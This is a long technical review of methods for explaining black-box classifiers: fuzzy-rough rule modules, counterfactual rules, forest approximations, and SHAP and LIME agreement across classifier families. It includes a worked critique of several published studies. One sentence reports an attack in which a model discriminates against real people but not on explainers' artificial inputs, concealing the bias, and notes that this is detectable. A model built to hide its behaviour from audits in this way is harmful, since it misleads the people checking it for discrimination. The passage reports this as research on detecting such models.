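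Tekin's benchmark also provides indirect evidence on whether conflict between rules is informative. For each case, Tekin measured conflict by how evenly the matching rules were divided between classes. Across the twelve classification datasets, conflict had an average rank correlation of 0.42 with the classifier's own uncertainty. When used to detect the classifier's mistakes, conflict ranked a misclassified case above a correctly classified one 58.6% of the time, compared with 50% for a random ranking and 76.6% for the classifier's own probabilities. Conflict can show a user which rules disagree, but it was worse at detecting mistakes than the probabilities most classifiers already provide.

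Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, tested more methods on more datasets, but with only one classifier family. They compared twelve ways of approximating a forest of 500 trees with a readable model, and added a decision tree trained on the true outcomes as a reference. They used 11 kinds of simulated data, with 100 repetitions each, and 67 real datasets, 39 of them for classification. On the real data, they built each approximation on nine tenths of the cases and tested it on the rest, rotating which tenth they held out. They tried to keep the models about equally simple, mainly by requiring each leaf of a tree to contain at least a tenth of the training cases.

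Only six of the twelve methods could handle the classification datasets. Of these, inTrees had the best average rank for agreement with the forest. It takes decision paths from the forest's own trees, simplifies them and arranges them in an ordered list. The next best were CTree, a decision tree that chooses features by statistical tests, and a standard decision tree, both trained on the forest's outputs. CTree did best on the datasets with the fewest features, and the standard tree did best on the largest datasets. For numerical outcomes, SLIM, a tree with a separate linear formula in each leaf, approximated the forest most closely on 23 of 28 datasets.

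inTrees, the winner for classification, needs access to the inside of the forest, whereas the Prolog module needs only a classifier's outputs. Someone with only those outputs would have to use one of the two trees. inTrees also selects its rules by how well they predict the true outcomes. The ranks don't show how large the differences between methods are, and the best of the six may still disagree with the forest often. Even so, both 2026 benchmarks suggest using a small decision tree, trained on the same outputs, as the baseline for a fuzzy-rough explainer.

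### Changing a case to test a rule

A counterfactual rule instead predicts that the classifier will change its answer if certain features change. *Region-aware Minimal Counterfactual Rules for Model-agnostic Explainable Classification* (Gagliardi, Alfeo and colleagues, 2025) describes RaMiCo, a method for building such rules. RaMiCo pairs cases from different classes, copies one feature value at a time from the second case to the first, and runs the classifier on the result. If the class changes, it records the substitution. It then averages similar substitutions into rules such as "if age increases from about 30 to about 35, the class changes from 0 to 1". RaMiCo draws pairs from near the boundary between classes, from typical members of each class, and at random, because each source yields rules that the others miss.

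To explain one case, RaMiCo finds the substitutions recorded for the most similar cases, applies them together, and checks whether the classifier gives the new class that the rule predicts. Gagliardi and colleagues call the share of successes "fidelity", although it differs from how often the rules and the classifier agree on unchanged cases. They measured it for a neural network and boosted trees on five datasets, two of them from a maker of machines for tissue paper. They compared RaMiCo with LORE and one other method. LORE fits decision trees to artificial cases, as C-LORE-F does in the retinopathy study. The other method took its feature changes from a tree surrogate.

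| Dataset | RaMiCo, network | LORE, network | Tree, network | RaMiCo, boosted trees | LORE, boosted trees | Tree, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 67.1% | 56.0% | 54.0% | 82.2% | 70.4% | 59.5% |
| Bulk (paper machines) | 83.4% | 61.6% | 73.7% | 70.6% | 58.5% | 73.6% |
| Car evaluation | 80.9% | 69.6% | 91.8% | 80.8% | 67.2% | 91.8% |
| Res (paper machines) | 94.3% | 77.2% | 84.1% | 82.5% | 72.3% | 87.5% |
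| Telco (customer loss) | 45.2% | 36.6% | 42.8% | 49.5% | 44.1% | 42.6% |

The averages were 73.7% for RaMiCo, 61.3% for LORE and 70.2% for the tree. RaMiCo beat the tree in six of the ten comparisons. On the Telco data, every method failed more than half the time, so a telephone company using these rules to see what would change the model's prediction for a customer would usually be wrong.

These results come from the training data, and performance on new cases could be lower. Longer rules also tend to score higher on this measure. On the income data, applying more recorded substitutions raised the success rate but changed more features. Replacing all of a patient's values with those of someone in the other class would succeed every time without explaining anything. Success rates are therefore comparable only between rules that change similar numbers of features.

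The same test would work for the module's counterfactual answers. For the printed answer, a program could make the two suggested changes to every positive patient of medium age and count how many the forest then classifies as negative. The answer, which now describes one woman's stored record, would then become a claim about the classifier with a known failure rate.

### The right answers from the wrong features

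High fidelity on new cases still doesn't show that the rules and the classifier use the same features. Suppose that glucose and BMI are both high or both low in 950 of 1,000 new women, and that a forest predicts positive when glucose is high and ignores BMI. The rule "if BMI is high, then positive; otherwise negative" agrees with the forest on those 950 women, so its fidelity is 0.95. Testing more women from the same population would give about the same fidelity. But if a woman lost weight because of the rule and her glucose stayed high, the forest would still classify her as positive.

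Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski (2024) write in *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model* that nobody had yet investigated whether rule-based approximations reach their decisions on the same basis as the black box. They require the rules and the black box to agree on both the decisions and the most important features behind them.

The usual method of learning rules does nothing to ensure the second. It starts with an empty antecedent and adds whichever condition most improves the rule's quality, a score that typically combines precision and coverage. Then it removes unnecessary conditions, sets aside the cases the rule covers, and begins the next rule. It chooses between glucose and BMI only by how well they separate the classifier's labels. If the available glucose conditions fit the forest's threshold badly, the method can choose BMI even though the forest doesn't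 use it.

Kozielski and colleagues add a ranking of the features by their importance to the black box, obtained with existing explanation methods. This ranking guides the choice of conditions, so that the rules use features that matter to the classifier. It can apply to the whole model or to a single case. The single-case version draws on rough-set methods for finding a reduct of one case, like the two reducts of case d in the six-patient table. The team tested this approach on 30 classification datasets. They also compared rules learned from a classifier's outputs with rules learned from the true labels, to find out whether approximating the classifier is necessary.

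The repair depends on the ranking being accurate. Nápoles and colleagues cite work showing that using Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, to measure feature importance creates mathematical problems. Rules built from a wrong ranking will still tend to match it, so a fair check needs evidence about the classifier from another source.

For random forests, the trees can provide that evidence. Mairhöfer and colleagues compared the features in each approximation of a forest with those its trees split on. In one simulation, the class depended on an either-or combination of two features among twenty. RuleFit, which combines rules with a regression formula, agreed best with the forest's predictions but matched its use of features poorly. On the real datasets, the method that picks the most typical tree in the forest matched the forest's features best, but its predictions for numerical outcomes were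 comparatively far from the forest's.

Mairhöfer and colleagues also checked whether the approximations avoided features that had no effect on the simulated outcome. They regard explanations that include such features as less reliable. That is right for someone studying the data, but not necessarily for someone auditing the forest, because a faithful explanation should include any irrelevant feature the forest splits on.

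Another way to check the reasons is to explain a classifier that is already readable. Gagliardi and colleagues applied RaMiCo to a decision tree and counted how many of the tree's leaves had a matching rule, meaning one with the same change in the same feature. With their largest samples, 94% of leaves had a match on the Res data, but 46% did on Telco and 39% on Adult. The Prolog module would have difficulty with any such test because its rules always include every feature.

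## The published test on six classifier families

Nápoles and colleagues ran their module on six classifier families to check that it works on any kind of classifier, as a model-agnostic explainer should. They compared the runs by average rule confidence and concluded that the module's behaviour was "highly similar" for all six. They did not check whether the rules for different classifiers agreed. Much of the similarity comes from the formula for rule confidence, which would have given similar averages even if the classes had been chosen by coin toss.

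### Ten datasets and six classifiers

The ten datasets are small:

| Dataset | Subject | Cases | Features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| statlog | credit card applications in Australia | 690 | 14 | 2 |
| crx | credit card applications | 653 | 15 | 2 |
| ecoli | locations of proteins in a cell | 336 | 7 | 8 |
| flags | nations and their flags | 194 | 28 | 8 |
| labor | labour agreements in Canada | 57 | 16 | 2 |
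| diabetes | the Pima women | 768 | 8 | 2 |
| vehicle | silhouettes of vehicles | 846 | 18 | 4 |
| vertebral | patients with spinal problems | 310 | 6 | 3 |
| vowel | vowels of British English | 990 | 13 | 11 |
| wine | chemical analyses of wines | 178 | 13 | 3 |

Two of them have very uneven classes. In ecoli, the largest class is 71 times the size of the smallest, and in flags it is 15 times the size.

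The ten data sets cover only nine different problems, because two of them, statlog and crx, are versions of the same credit data. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (Australian Credit Approval)* says that the repository also holds the statlog file in a slightly different form, as the Credit Screening data. SCI2S's *Credit Approval data set* describes crx as the Australian data with one more feature, and gives 653 cases out of an original 690.

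The main experiments used a random forest. An appendix repeated them with five other classifiers:

- a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes;
- logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the sum into a probability;
- k-nearest neighbours, which takes a vote among the k most similar known cases;
- naïve Bayes, which treats each feature as separate evidence and multiplies the results;
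- LightGBM, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

For each classifier, Nápoles and colleagues varied the number of symbols per feature from 2 to 20 and the smoothing parameter λ from 0 to 1, using both distances and four implicators. They plotted only the Gödel and Łukasiewicz results because the other two implicators gave the same results. There are eight surface plots per classifier, 48 in all, and each shows the average rule confidence on the ten datasets against either λ or the number of symbols.

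The appendix has no table of these averages and no statistic for how similar two surfaces are, so "highly similar" is a judgement made by looking at the plots. The appendix also does not give the classifiers' accuracies or how often they agreed on a case.

### Findings and recommended settings

Łukasiewicz gave the highest confidence and Gödel the lowest. The refined distance gave higher values than the simple one when there were few symbols. Confidence rose with λ. On most datasets it also rose with the number of symbols, but levelled off between five and ten. Nápoles and colleagues add that λ had more influence than the number of symbols for several of the classifiers in the appendix.

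They recommend five symbols, λ = 1 and either Łukasiewicz or Fodor, with the refined distance when there are few symbols. However, when discussing LightGBM, they recommend the largest values of both λ and the number of symbols, which would mean 20 symbols per feature.

Their warning that λ above 1 might give "unrealistically high confidence values" is easy to check with hard labels and the formula 1 − exp(−λd*), where d* is the distance to the nearest opposing rule:

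| λ | One differing symbol | Two differing symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.393 | 0.632 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.865 |
| 2 | 0.865 | 0.982 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.998 |

The warning is right, but the table shows no qualitative change at λ = 1. A confidence of 0.865 for two differing symbols is no more realistic than 0.632 or 0.982, because there is no outside quantity that the confidence should match. If average confidence measured the quality of an explanation, as the appendix assumes, λ = 3 would be better than λ = 1. The researchers reject such values as unrealistic, so they are using some other standard of quality, which they don't state.

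### Three findings that any labels would produce

The formula determines the direction of three of the findings, whatever classes and probabilities the classifier returns. To compute the confidence of a rule x, the method compares x with every rule y. Each comparison uses the similarity of y to x, written a, and y's membership in the class of x, written b. The implicator turns a and b into a value I(a, b). The confidence of x is the smallest such value over all y, or x's own class probability if that is smaller. For this reason, a change that, for every y, either raises I(a, b) or leaves it the same cannot lower the confidence.

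**Łukasiewicz is never below Gödel.** If a ≤ b, both implicators return 1. If a > b, Gödel returns b and Łukasiewicz returns 1 − a + b, which is at least b because a ≤ 1. Similar algebra shows that Łukasiewicz is never below Fodor or Goguen either, so it had to rank first or tie for first among the four.

The refined distance never gives a lower confidence than the simple one. When two rules have different symbols for a feature, both distances add 1. When they share a symbol, the simple distance adds 0 and the refined distance adds 0 or more. The refined distance is therefore at least as large, so *a* in I(*a*, *b*) gets smaller or stays the same. An implicator never decreases when its first argument decreases, so I(*a*, *b*) cannot decrease.

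**A larger λ never lowers confidence.** The similarity contains the factor exp(−λd) with d ≥ 0, so raising λ either shrinks a or leaves it unchanged. The rest of the argument is the same as for the distances.

The last two proofs are instances of a general property that Theerens and colleagues call relation monotonicity. If one similarity relation never exceeds another, it gives every case an equal or higher membership in the lower approximation. They proved this for a wide family of averages as well as for the plain minimum, so replacing the minimum with an ordered weighted average would not have made these two findings more informative.

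None of the proofs mentions where the labels came from. The six patients with glucose and BMI readings can illustrate this. Suppose that instead of using the forest we toss a coin for each woman, and that a, c and e come out negative and b, d and f positive. Suppose also that a perverse classifier calls only case a positive, although she is the one woman with both low glucose and low BMI. The mean confidences with hard labels, assuming a membership of 0.9 for every symbol in the last column, are:

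| Source of the labels | λ = 0.25, simple | λ = 0.5, simple | λ = 1, simple | λ = 1, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 0.307 | 0.513 | 0.748 | 0.757 |
| Coin tosses | 0.221 | 0.393 | 0.632 | 0.650 |
| Only case a positive | 0.336 | 0.553 | 0.787 | 0.793 |

Every row rises from left to right, as it must, but its level depends on the labels. Coin tosses scatter the classes, so each woman has an opposing rule one symbol away and the mean is low. The perverse classifier scores highest because it isolates one woman in a corner of the table, which leaves most of the others with no opposing rule nearby. A high level is therefore not a sign of a good classifier.

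### Why the curves also bend alike

The formula also determines the shape of the λ curves. At λ = 0, exp(−λd) is 1 for every pair, so all the rules are treated as fully similar, however different their symbols are. With hard labels and at least two classes, every confidence is therefore 0. As λ grows, each rule's confidence rises quickly and then flattens towards 1, and so does the average. The "saturating" behaviour that Nápoles and colleagues observed for one classifier after another is the shape of the function 1 − exp(−λd*).

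It also limits how much the classifiers can differ at the recommended setting. With λ = 1, a rule whose nearest opponent differs in at least one symbol scores between 0.632 and 1. Under the simple distance, only rules contradicted by another rule with exactly the same symbols score lower. The Gödel implicator, by the printed formula, gives 0 for any classifier that uses two or more classes, so the 24 Gödel surfaces should all be flat, with identical values for all six classifiers.

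The finding that λ matters more than the number of symbols depends partly on the ranges tested. The tested values of λ start at 0, where confidence is zero, while the number of symbols starts at two, which is already enough for rules to differ. If the researchers had varied λ only from 0.5 to 1, the confidence of a rule two symbols from its nearest opponent would have risen by 0.233 instead of 0.865.

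Scores would also vary between datasets in a similar way for all six classifiers, because the classifiers share the same antecedents and scores tend to rise with the number of features. A surface with the ten datasets along one axis can therefore keep much of its shape when the classifier changes.

### The number of symbols

The effect of adding symbols, by contrast, is uncertain. For example, suppose a classifier uses one feature and puts two women with normalised readings of 0.45 and 0.55 in different classes. With two symbols centred at 0.25 and 0.75, the boundary between the words is at 0.5, so the first woman is "low" and the second is "high". With λ = 1 and the simple distance, each rule has a confidence of 0.632. With three symbols centred at 0.17, 0.5 and 0.83, both women are "medium" and both rules have a confidence of 0.

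Confidence can fall when symbols are added because fuzzy c-means recalculates all the centres for each number of symbols, so a boundary that separated two women can move and leave them with the same symbols. If each new vocabulary only subdivided the old symbols, women with different symbols would keep different symbols, and confidence could only rise or stay the same. Nápoles and colleagues found that more symbols do not always raise confidence, which is therefore an empirical observation about these datasets.

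The distance between rules still tends to rise strongly with the number of symbols, for reasons that have little to do with the classifier. If the readings are spread evenly over c symbols, two women picked at random have the same symbol on a given feature with probability 1/c. On eight unrelated features, their rules differ on average in 4 symbols with a vocabulary of two, 6.4 with five and 7.6 with twenty. Opposing rules move apart along with all the others. The choice of distance also mattered mainly when there were few symbols, because the two distances differ only in how they treat shared symbols, which are rare with a vocabulary of twenty.

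Nápoles and colleagues remark that the certainty of the rules approaches that of the original cases as the number of symbols goes to infinity. This is true of the symbols' precision, which approaches that of the numbers, but not of the distances between symbols, because the module discards their order. Once every reading has its own symbol, glucose levels of 0.601 and 0.602 are as far apart as 0 and 1.

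### What carries over to a new classifier

The runs show that the program works with six kinds of classifier, on problems with two to eleven classes, with numerical and categorical features and with some very rare classes. CHIRPS could not have explained five of the six classifiers, because it needs a forest's trees. Nápoles and colleagues note that LORE is not suitable for problems with more than two classes.

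The researchers used the support vector machine with the default settings of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning. According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.svm.SVC*, this classifier does not estimate class probabilities unless the user asks for them before training. The module still works because it sets the missing probabilities to 1, whereas a module that needed them would have failed.

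If the other classifiers supplied probabilities to the scoring, however, the comparison mixed two scales. With two classes, for instance, a vote among five neighbours can only give the winning class a probability of 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and a rule's confidence cannot exceed that probability. The support vector machine's rules would have had no such limit. The article reports no such difference, which fits the earlier evidence from case 504 that the program used hard labels throughout, though the plots alone are not enough to be sure.

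Someone who replaces a random forest with LightGBM can also expect confidence to respond to λ in the same way and can probably keep five symbols, which saves work. Five symbols may still describe one classifier better than the other, because one classifier's boundary at a glucose level of 0.6 may fall between two symbols while the other's boundary at 0.7 falls in the middle of one. Average confidence can stay high for both if few patients lie near the boundary.

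Nápoles and colleagues go further and say that the comparison showed the module to be "truly model-agnostic". The comparison wasn't needed to show this in the usual sense, since the module needs only a class for each case. Average confidence can't support the claim that the explanations are equally good for every classifier, or that different classifiers received similar explanations, though a reader could easily take the phrase to mean either.

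### A logistic regression for the six patients

Suppose someone trains a logistic regression on the data from which the six patients come. It gives glucose and BMI equal weight. In effect, each "medium" is worth one point and each "high" two, and a woman with three points or more is positive. The forest, as before, goes by glucose alone and calls everyone above "low" positive. With hard labels, the simple distance and λ = 1, the two rule bases compare as follows:

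| Case | Glucose | BMI | Forest's class | Confidence | Logistic regression's class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | low | low | negative | 0.865 | negative | 0.865 |
| b | low | medium | negative | 0.632 | negative | 0.632 |
| c | medium | medium | positive | 0.632 | negative | 0.632 |
| d | medium | high | positive | 0.865 | positive | 0.632 |
| e | high | high | positive | 0.865 | positive | 0.865 |
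| f | high | medium | positive | 0.632 | positive | 0.632 |
| Mean | | | | 0.748 | | 0.710 |

The classifiers disagree about case c, although their means are close and would be hard to tell apart on a surface plot. The forest's rule is "if glucose is medium and BMI is medium, then positive". The logistic regression's rule has the same conditions but concludes "negative", and both rules have a confidence of 0.632. In the forest's rule base, the nearest case to c with the opposite prediction is b, who has lower glucose. In the logistic regression's rule base, it is d, who has higher BMI, or f, who has higher glucose. All three differ from c by one symbol, and the confidence score does not show which patient determined it.

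Only case d's confidence changes, although the two classifiers agree about her. Her score drops from 0.865 to 0.632 because c, her neighbour in the table, has changed class. A user who compared the two columns of scores to find where the classifiers differ would therefore pick patient d instead of patient c.

Similar averages cannot show that two classifiers received similar explanations, because the scores can be identical even when every rule disagrees. With two classes and hard labels, confidence depends only on which rules have different classes, so swapping the two classes leaves it unchanged. A third classifier that gave every patient the opposite label from the forest would have the same confidence for every rule, the same mean, and the same curve for every setting, although all six of its rules would contradict the forest's.

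### Equal labels give identical rule bases

The opposite problem arises when classifiers agree on the stored cases but work differently. If we lower the logistic regression's threshold from three points to two, case c becomes positive, and the logistic regression gives all six women the same class as the forest. But it still adds up glucose and BMI, while the forest ignores BMI. A new woman with low glucose and high BMI has two points, so the logistic regression classifies her as positive and the forest classifies her as negative.

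The module produces identical rule bases for both classifiers. The antecedents match because they depend only on the patients, and the consequents match because the classes do. With hard labels every probability is 1, the confidence is calculated only from antecedents and classes, and nothing else enters a rule. The same proof works for any two classifiers that assign the same hard labels, whatever the number of cases. It also covers everything the chatbot derives from the rules, including its top rules and counterfactual answers.

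Such agreement is common when the stored cases include the classifiers' training data, because a forest of fully grown trees, the default in scikit-learn, reproduces nearly all of its training labels. In *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (2026), for example, a random forest scored 1.00 on its training data and 0.947 on held-out data.

*Why do Random Forests Work?* (2024) examined forests in which each tree learned from all the training cases and fitted them completely. On those cases, such forests behave like a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, since each training case is its own nearest neighbour. On new cases they give smoother predictions. If the Prolog module used only the training cases and hard labels, it would build the same rules from the forest, the nearest-neighbour classifier or the true labels.

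The diabetes example probably comes close to this. If the rule base covers all 768 women and the forest reproduced every diagnosis it trained on, its labels differed from the recorded ones only for the 36 test patients it misclassified (4.7% of the total). The other 732 rules would have the same conditions and conclusions if the module had used the recorded diagnoses instead of the forest's predictions. A logistic regression fits its training data less closely, so it would probably disagree with the forest on more of the 768 women, but the appendix does not report how many.

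## Whether equally accurate classifiers share an explanation

Two classifiers can be equally accurate and still disagree about many cases. If each classifies 90 of 100 patients correctly but they make their ten mistakes on different patients, they disagree about 20. Researchers call the models that perform about equally well on the same data a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. If L* is the lowest loss (a measure of error) among the models under consideration, the Rashomon set contains every model with a loss of at most L* + ε, where ε is a tolerance that someone has to choose.

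*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three properties of a set of equally accurate classifiers: how many models it contains, how often they classify a case differently, and whether models that give a case the same class rely on the same features. Recent studies mostly find that the features differ, but some of the difference they measure comes from retraining or the explanation method rather than the type of classifier.

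### What agreement would prove

Some researchers think an explanation should reflect patterns in the data. On this view, if glucose really predicts diabetes, every good model should use it, and an explanation that turns up for only one model is suspect. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. In the group based on this idea, researchers train more models on the same data and compare the explanations for the same case, or check whether the features marked as important for one model are also important for another. For counterfactuals, some accept a suggested change only if it also changes the class in a second model.

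DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, cautions on the review's companion website that different kinds of models may learn different but equally valid reasons. It is therefore unclear whether their explanations should match, and neither high nor low agreement necessarily reflects quality. In the example of wolves and huskies, five classifiers trained on photographs with snow behind every wolf would probably all use the snow, and faithful explanations of them would agree. That would be useful to know about the photographs, but snow would still not be a good way to recognise a wolf. Explanations can also agree because the method ignores the classifier, which is why the antecedents of the fuzzy-rough rules always match.

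In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), Rawal, Delaney and colleagues argue that explanations should show how similar models differ, because people need to know this to choose between them. They apply three principles from their earlier paper, *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025). An explanation should depend on the case, it should depend on the model ("model relativism"), and it should not depend on what the model does with unrealistic inputs ("on-manifold evaluation").

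They object to scoring explanations against a fixed correct answer. In their example, one linear model gives two features the weights 0.7 and 0.3, and a similar model gives them 0.5 and 0.3. The first feature counts 2.3 times as much as the second in one model and 1.7 times as much in the other. Metrics that compare only the signs and order of the feature weights give the same explanation the same score against both models. Rank correlation, which several of the studies of equally accurate models use, also misses this difference.

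Whether equally accurate classifiers should share an explanation depends on what the explanation is for. A researcher studying diabetes wants to find the patterns that good models share, while a person refused a loan wants to know how the model used in that decision led to the refusal, even if the reasons would have been different with another bank's model. An explainer for black-box classifiers meets the loan applicant's need, so its explanations should change when the classifier's logic changes.

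### Behaviour between the stored cases

SHAP attributions can change in this way even when fuzzy-rough rules cannot, because SHAP runs the classifier on new inputs. For a set S of features, let v(S) be the classifier's average output when the case keeps its own values for the features in S and takes the others from rows of a background dataset:

v(S) = average over background rows Z of f(x_S, Z_rest).

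A feature's attribution is the average amount by which v rises when that feature joins the set, taken over every order in which the features could join. With two features, this gives

φ(glucose) = ½ [v(glucose) − v(none)] + ½ [v(both) − v(BMI)].

The six-patient table shows what follows. The forest, which goes by glucose alone, and the logistic regression with its threshold lowered to two points give all six women the same classes. We can now explain case d, who has medium glucose and high BMI, using the six women as the background and counting "positive" as 1 and "negative" as 0:

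| Quantity | Forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| v(glucose) | 1 | 0.833 |
| v(BMI) | 0.667 | 1 |
| v(both) | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution to glucose | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| Attribution to BMI | 0 | 0.250 |

SHAP attributes the forest's decision entirely to glucose and the logistic regression's mostly to BMI. Both attributions are correct, and a fuzzy-rough rule base would be the same for both classifiers. The attributions differ because the models classify two combinations of glucose and BMI differently, neither of which occurs in any woman in the table. The logistic regression classifies low glucose with high BMI as positive, while the forest classifies medium glucose with low BMI as positive.

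Real models differ in the same way. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in science, compares accurate models that differ only in their random seed. Their predictions can agree on the observed data even when their gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to each input, differ. Most of the true gradients were around 0.1, and the gradients varied between models by about as much, with a variance above 0.01 and therefore a standard deviation above 0.1.

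A drawback of this sensitivity is that attributions can differ because of patients who do not exist, as they do for case d if low glucose never occurs with high BMI. The sensitivity also makes deception possible. Rawal and colleagues describe an attack in which a model discriminates against real people but not on the artificial inputs that explainers use, so the explanations do not reveal the discrimination.

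Rawal and colleagues' own method, AXE, avoids artificial inputs. It takes the n features an explanation ranks highest and, using only those features, finds the stored cases most similar to the one being explained. The explanation scores well if the classes the model gave those neighbours predict the class it gave the case being explained. They report that AXE detected the attack every time.

But AXE uses only the model's outputs on the stored cases. The forest and the logistic regression have identical outputs on the six women, so AXE would give any explanation the same score for both, although only one uses BMI. AXE therefore cannot fully meet the principle of model relativism, which also covers models that make similar predictions by different means. The fuzzy-rough module has the same protection against the attack and the same limitation.

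### Five classifiers on 24 datasets

In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) tested whether classifiers that make the same prediction for a case also have the same explanation for it. The study trained five classifiers on each of 24 datasets, including the Pima data: three boosted-tree models (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), a random forest and logistic regression. It used default settings and repeated the training with three random seeds, holding out a fifth of the data for testing each time.

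It then selected test cases that all five models classified the same way and calculated SHAP attributions for each model. It compared the models' feature rankings in pairs using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Five models make ten pairs, so the 93,510 comparisons come from 9,351 cases.

The tree models had an average correlation of 0.676 with each other and 0.415 with logistic regression. Pairs of boosted-tree models agreed most, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.73, while the random forest's correlations with them were about 0.6. Over all pairs, 35.4% of the correlations were below 0.5, the study's cut-off for substantial disagreement. On 20 of the datasets, 55.6% of the pairs that included logistic regression were below 0.5. If that rate held across all 24 datasets, about a fifth of the pairs of tree models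 were also below 0.5, so some tree models disagreed substantially with each other.

The models also disagreed about the features that people would notice. In 76.8% of pairs, they ranked a different set of three features highest. On census data, XGBoost's predictions of income depended mainly on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's depended mainly on years of education, sex and age. Someone checking for sex discrimination would notice a problem in only one of these explanations, even for people whom both models put in the same class.

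Thackshanaramana also gives a mathematical reason for the gap. In a linear model, the attribution to feature j is

φ_j = w_j (x_j − average of x_j),

where w_j is the feature's weight, so the attribution to BMI does not depend on the patient's glucose. In a tree model it can, because a tree may split on BMI only for patients with high glucose. The study argues that if the true outcome depends on such an interaction, the gap between the two families remains however much data they learn from.

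This is less surprising than the title suggests, because SHAP attributions for a given background depend only on the classifier's outputs. The study's own proof uses this fact. If a random forest and a logistic regression gave the same output for every input, they would have the same attributions. The classifier family matters because it limits which functions a model can learn, and different functions have different explanations.

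The five models in the experiment were different functions. The study defines two models as equivalent if they agree on the whole dataset, but on average all five agreed on only 68.3% of the test cases. It then compared explanations on the cases where they did agree. Two models that predict the same class can still give it different probabilities. One may give a patient a 55% chance of diabetes and the other 95%, and SHAP usually explains the probability or an underlying score.

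The models also differed in accuracy, with averages over 24 datasets ranging from 0.792 for logistic regression to 0.827 for XGBoost. The study counts all five as members of the Rashomon set without stating an accuracy tolerance. The averages can also hide larger differences on some datasets.

One of its examples doesn't match its own measure. All the models classify one defendant in the COMPAS data on reoffending as high-risk, but XGBoost's largest attribution is to prior convictions and logistic regression's is to age. The study reports a correlation of 0.30 between the two sets of attributions, but ranking the six features by the printed values gives 0.66, above the cut-off. The rankings are therefore fairly similar overall, even though the top feature differs.

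A more serious problem is that every comparison between a tree model and logistic regression changed the explainer as well as the classifier. The study used TreeSHAP for the tree models and KernelSHAP for logistic regression. TreeSHAP calculates attributions from the structure of the trees, while KernelSHAP estimates them by running the model on a sample of mixed inputs. Random error in KernelSHAP was small, with a variance of 0.007 compared with 0.145 between models. But the two versions of SHAP can also differ systematically, because they may fill in absent features differently.

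A check with LIME, which works the same way on every model, suggests that this may matter:

| Explainer | Between tree models | Tree model and logistic regression | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, 24 datasets | 0.676 | 0.415 | 0.261 |
| LIME, 5 datasets | 0.658 | 0.580 | 0.078 |

Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME itself, which fits a linear model around each case and so makes different classifiers look more alike. That is plausible, but the use of two versions of SHAP could also have caused part of the original gap. In that case too, switching to LIME would hardly change agreement between tree models but would raise agreement with logistic regression. The LIME check also covered only five of the datasets, so the two gaps are not directly comparable. Running KernelSHAP on all five models with the same background data would distinguish between the two explanations.

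### Changing the family or retraining the model

Two models' explanations may differ because the models belong to different families, or only because they were trained separately. The March 2026 study tried to rule out separate training as the cause with a control on 20 datasets, using the same training and test cases throughout. The explanations from XGBoost and logistic regression had a mean correlation of 0.369, while those from two XGBoost models with different seeds always had a correlation of exactly 1. Thackshanaramana calls this the paper's central result and concludes that the classifier family accounts for the entire gap.

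The control does not show this. At its default settings, XGBoost builds every tree from all the training cases and all the features, so the seed has no effect and both runs should produce the same model. We would expect a perfect correlation on 20 datasets when comparing two identical models. A fair control would use a model that changes when retrained, such as a random forest, or would give XGBoost a different sample of the training data each time.

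Another experiment in the same study comes closer, because it includes pairs of neural networks with the same design:

| Pair | Mean rank correlation | Pairs below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree models | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear model and tree model | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural network and tree model | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear model and neural network | 0.509 | 46.9% |

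Explanations from two neural networks agree barely more than those from a linear model and a tree model. Thackshanaramana accepts that this complicates the claim about model families and suggests that neural networks reach different solutions depending on their random starting point.

Apicella and colleagues studied such random influences separately. They trained groups of 100 neural networks, varying either the initial weights, the order of the training data, or dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Varying the initial weights often produced fewer near-optimal networks, but those networks disagreed on a larger share of cases. This is notable because a case counted as a disagreement if at least two networks differed on it, so adding networks can raise this share but never lower it. On tabular data, initial weights also generally caused the largest differences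 in which features mattered most, even though the researchers compared explanations only when both networks predicted the same class. On images, the three influences differed less.

Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, measured how explanations differed between training runs of the same model and between models, using KernelSHAP for every model. Their six models predicted whether each of 5,964 shipments of medical supplies went by air rather than by truck or ship. They trained each model 100 times to measure accuracy, using a new split of the data each time, and calculated SHAP attributions for the first 20 runs. They compared the five most important features using the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of features on both lists by the number on either. Two lists of five with three features in common score 3/7, or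 0.43.

After averaging each model's attributions over the 20 runs, the mean similarity between models was 0.44, and pairs ranged from 0.11 (one shared feature) to 1. Averaging removes much of the variation due to retraining, so most of this disagreement probably comes from differences between the models. Retraining the same model gave a similarity of 0.80 for gradient boosting and 0.76 for the random forest, but only 0.38 for the least stable neural network. Switching models therefore usually changed the main reasons more than retraining a tree model did, but retraining that network changed them at least as much as switching.

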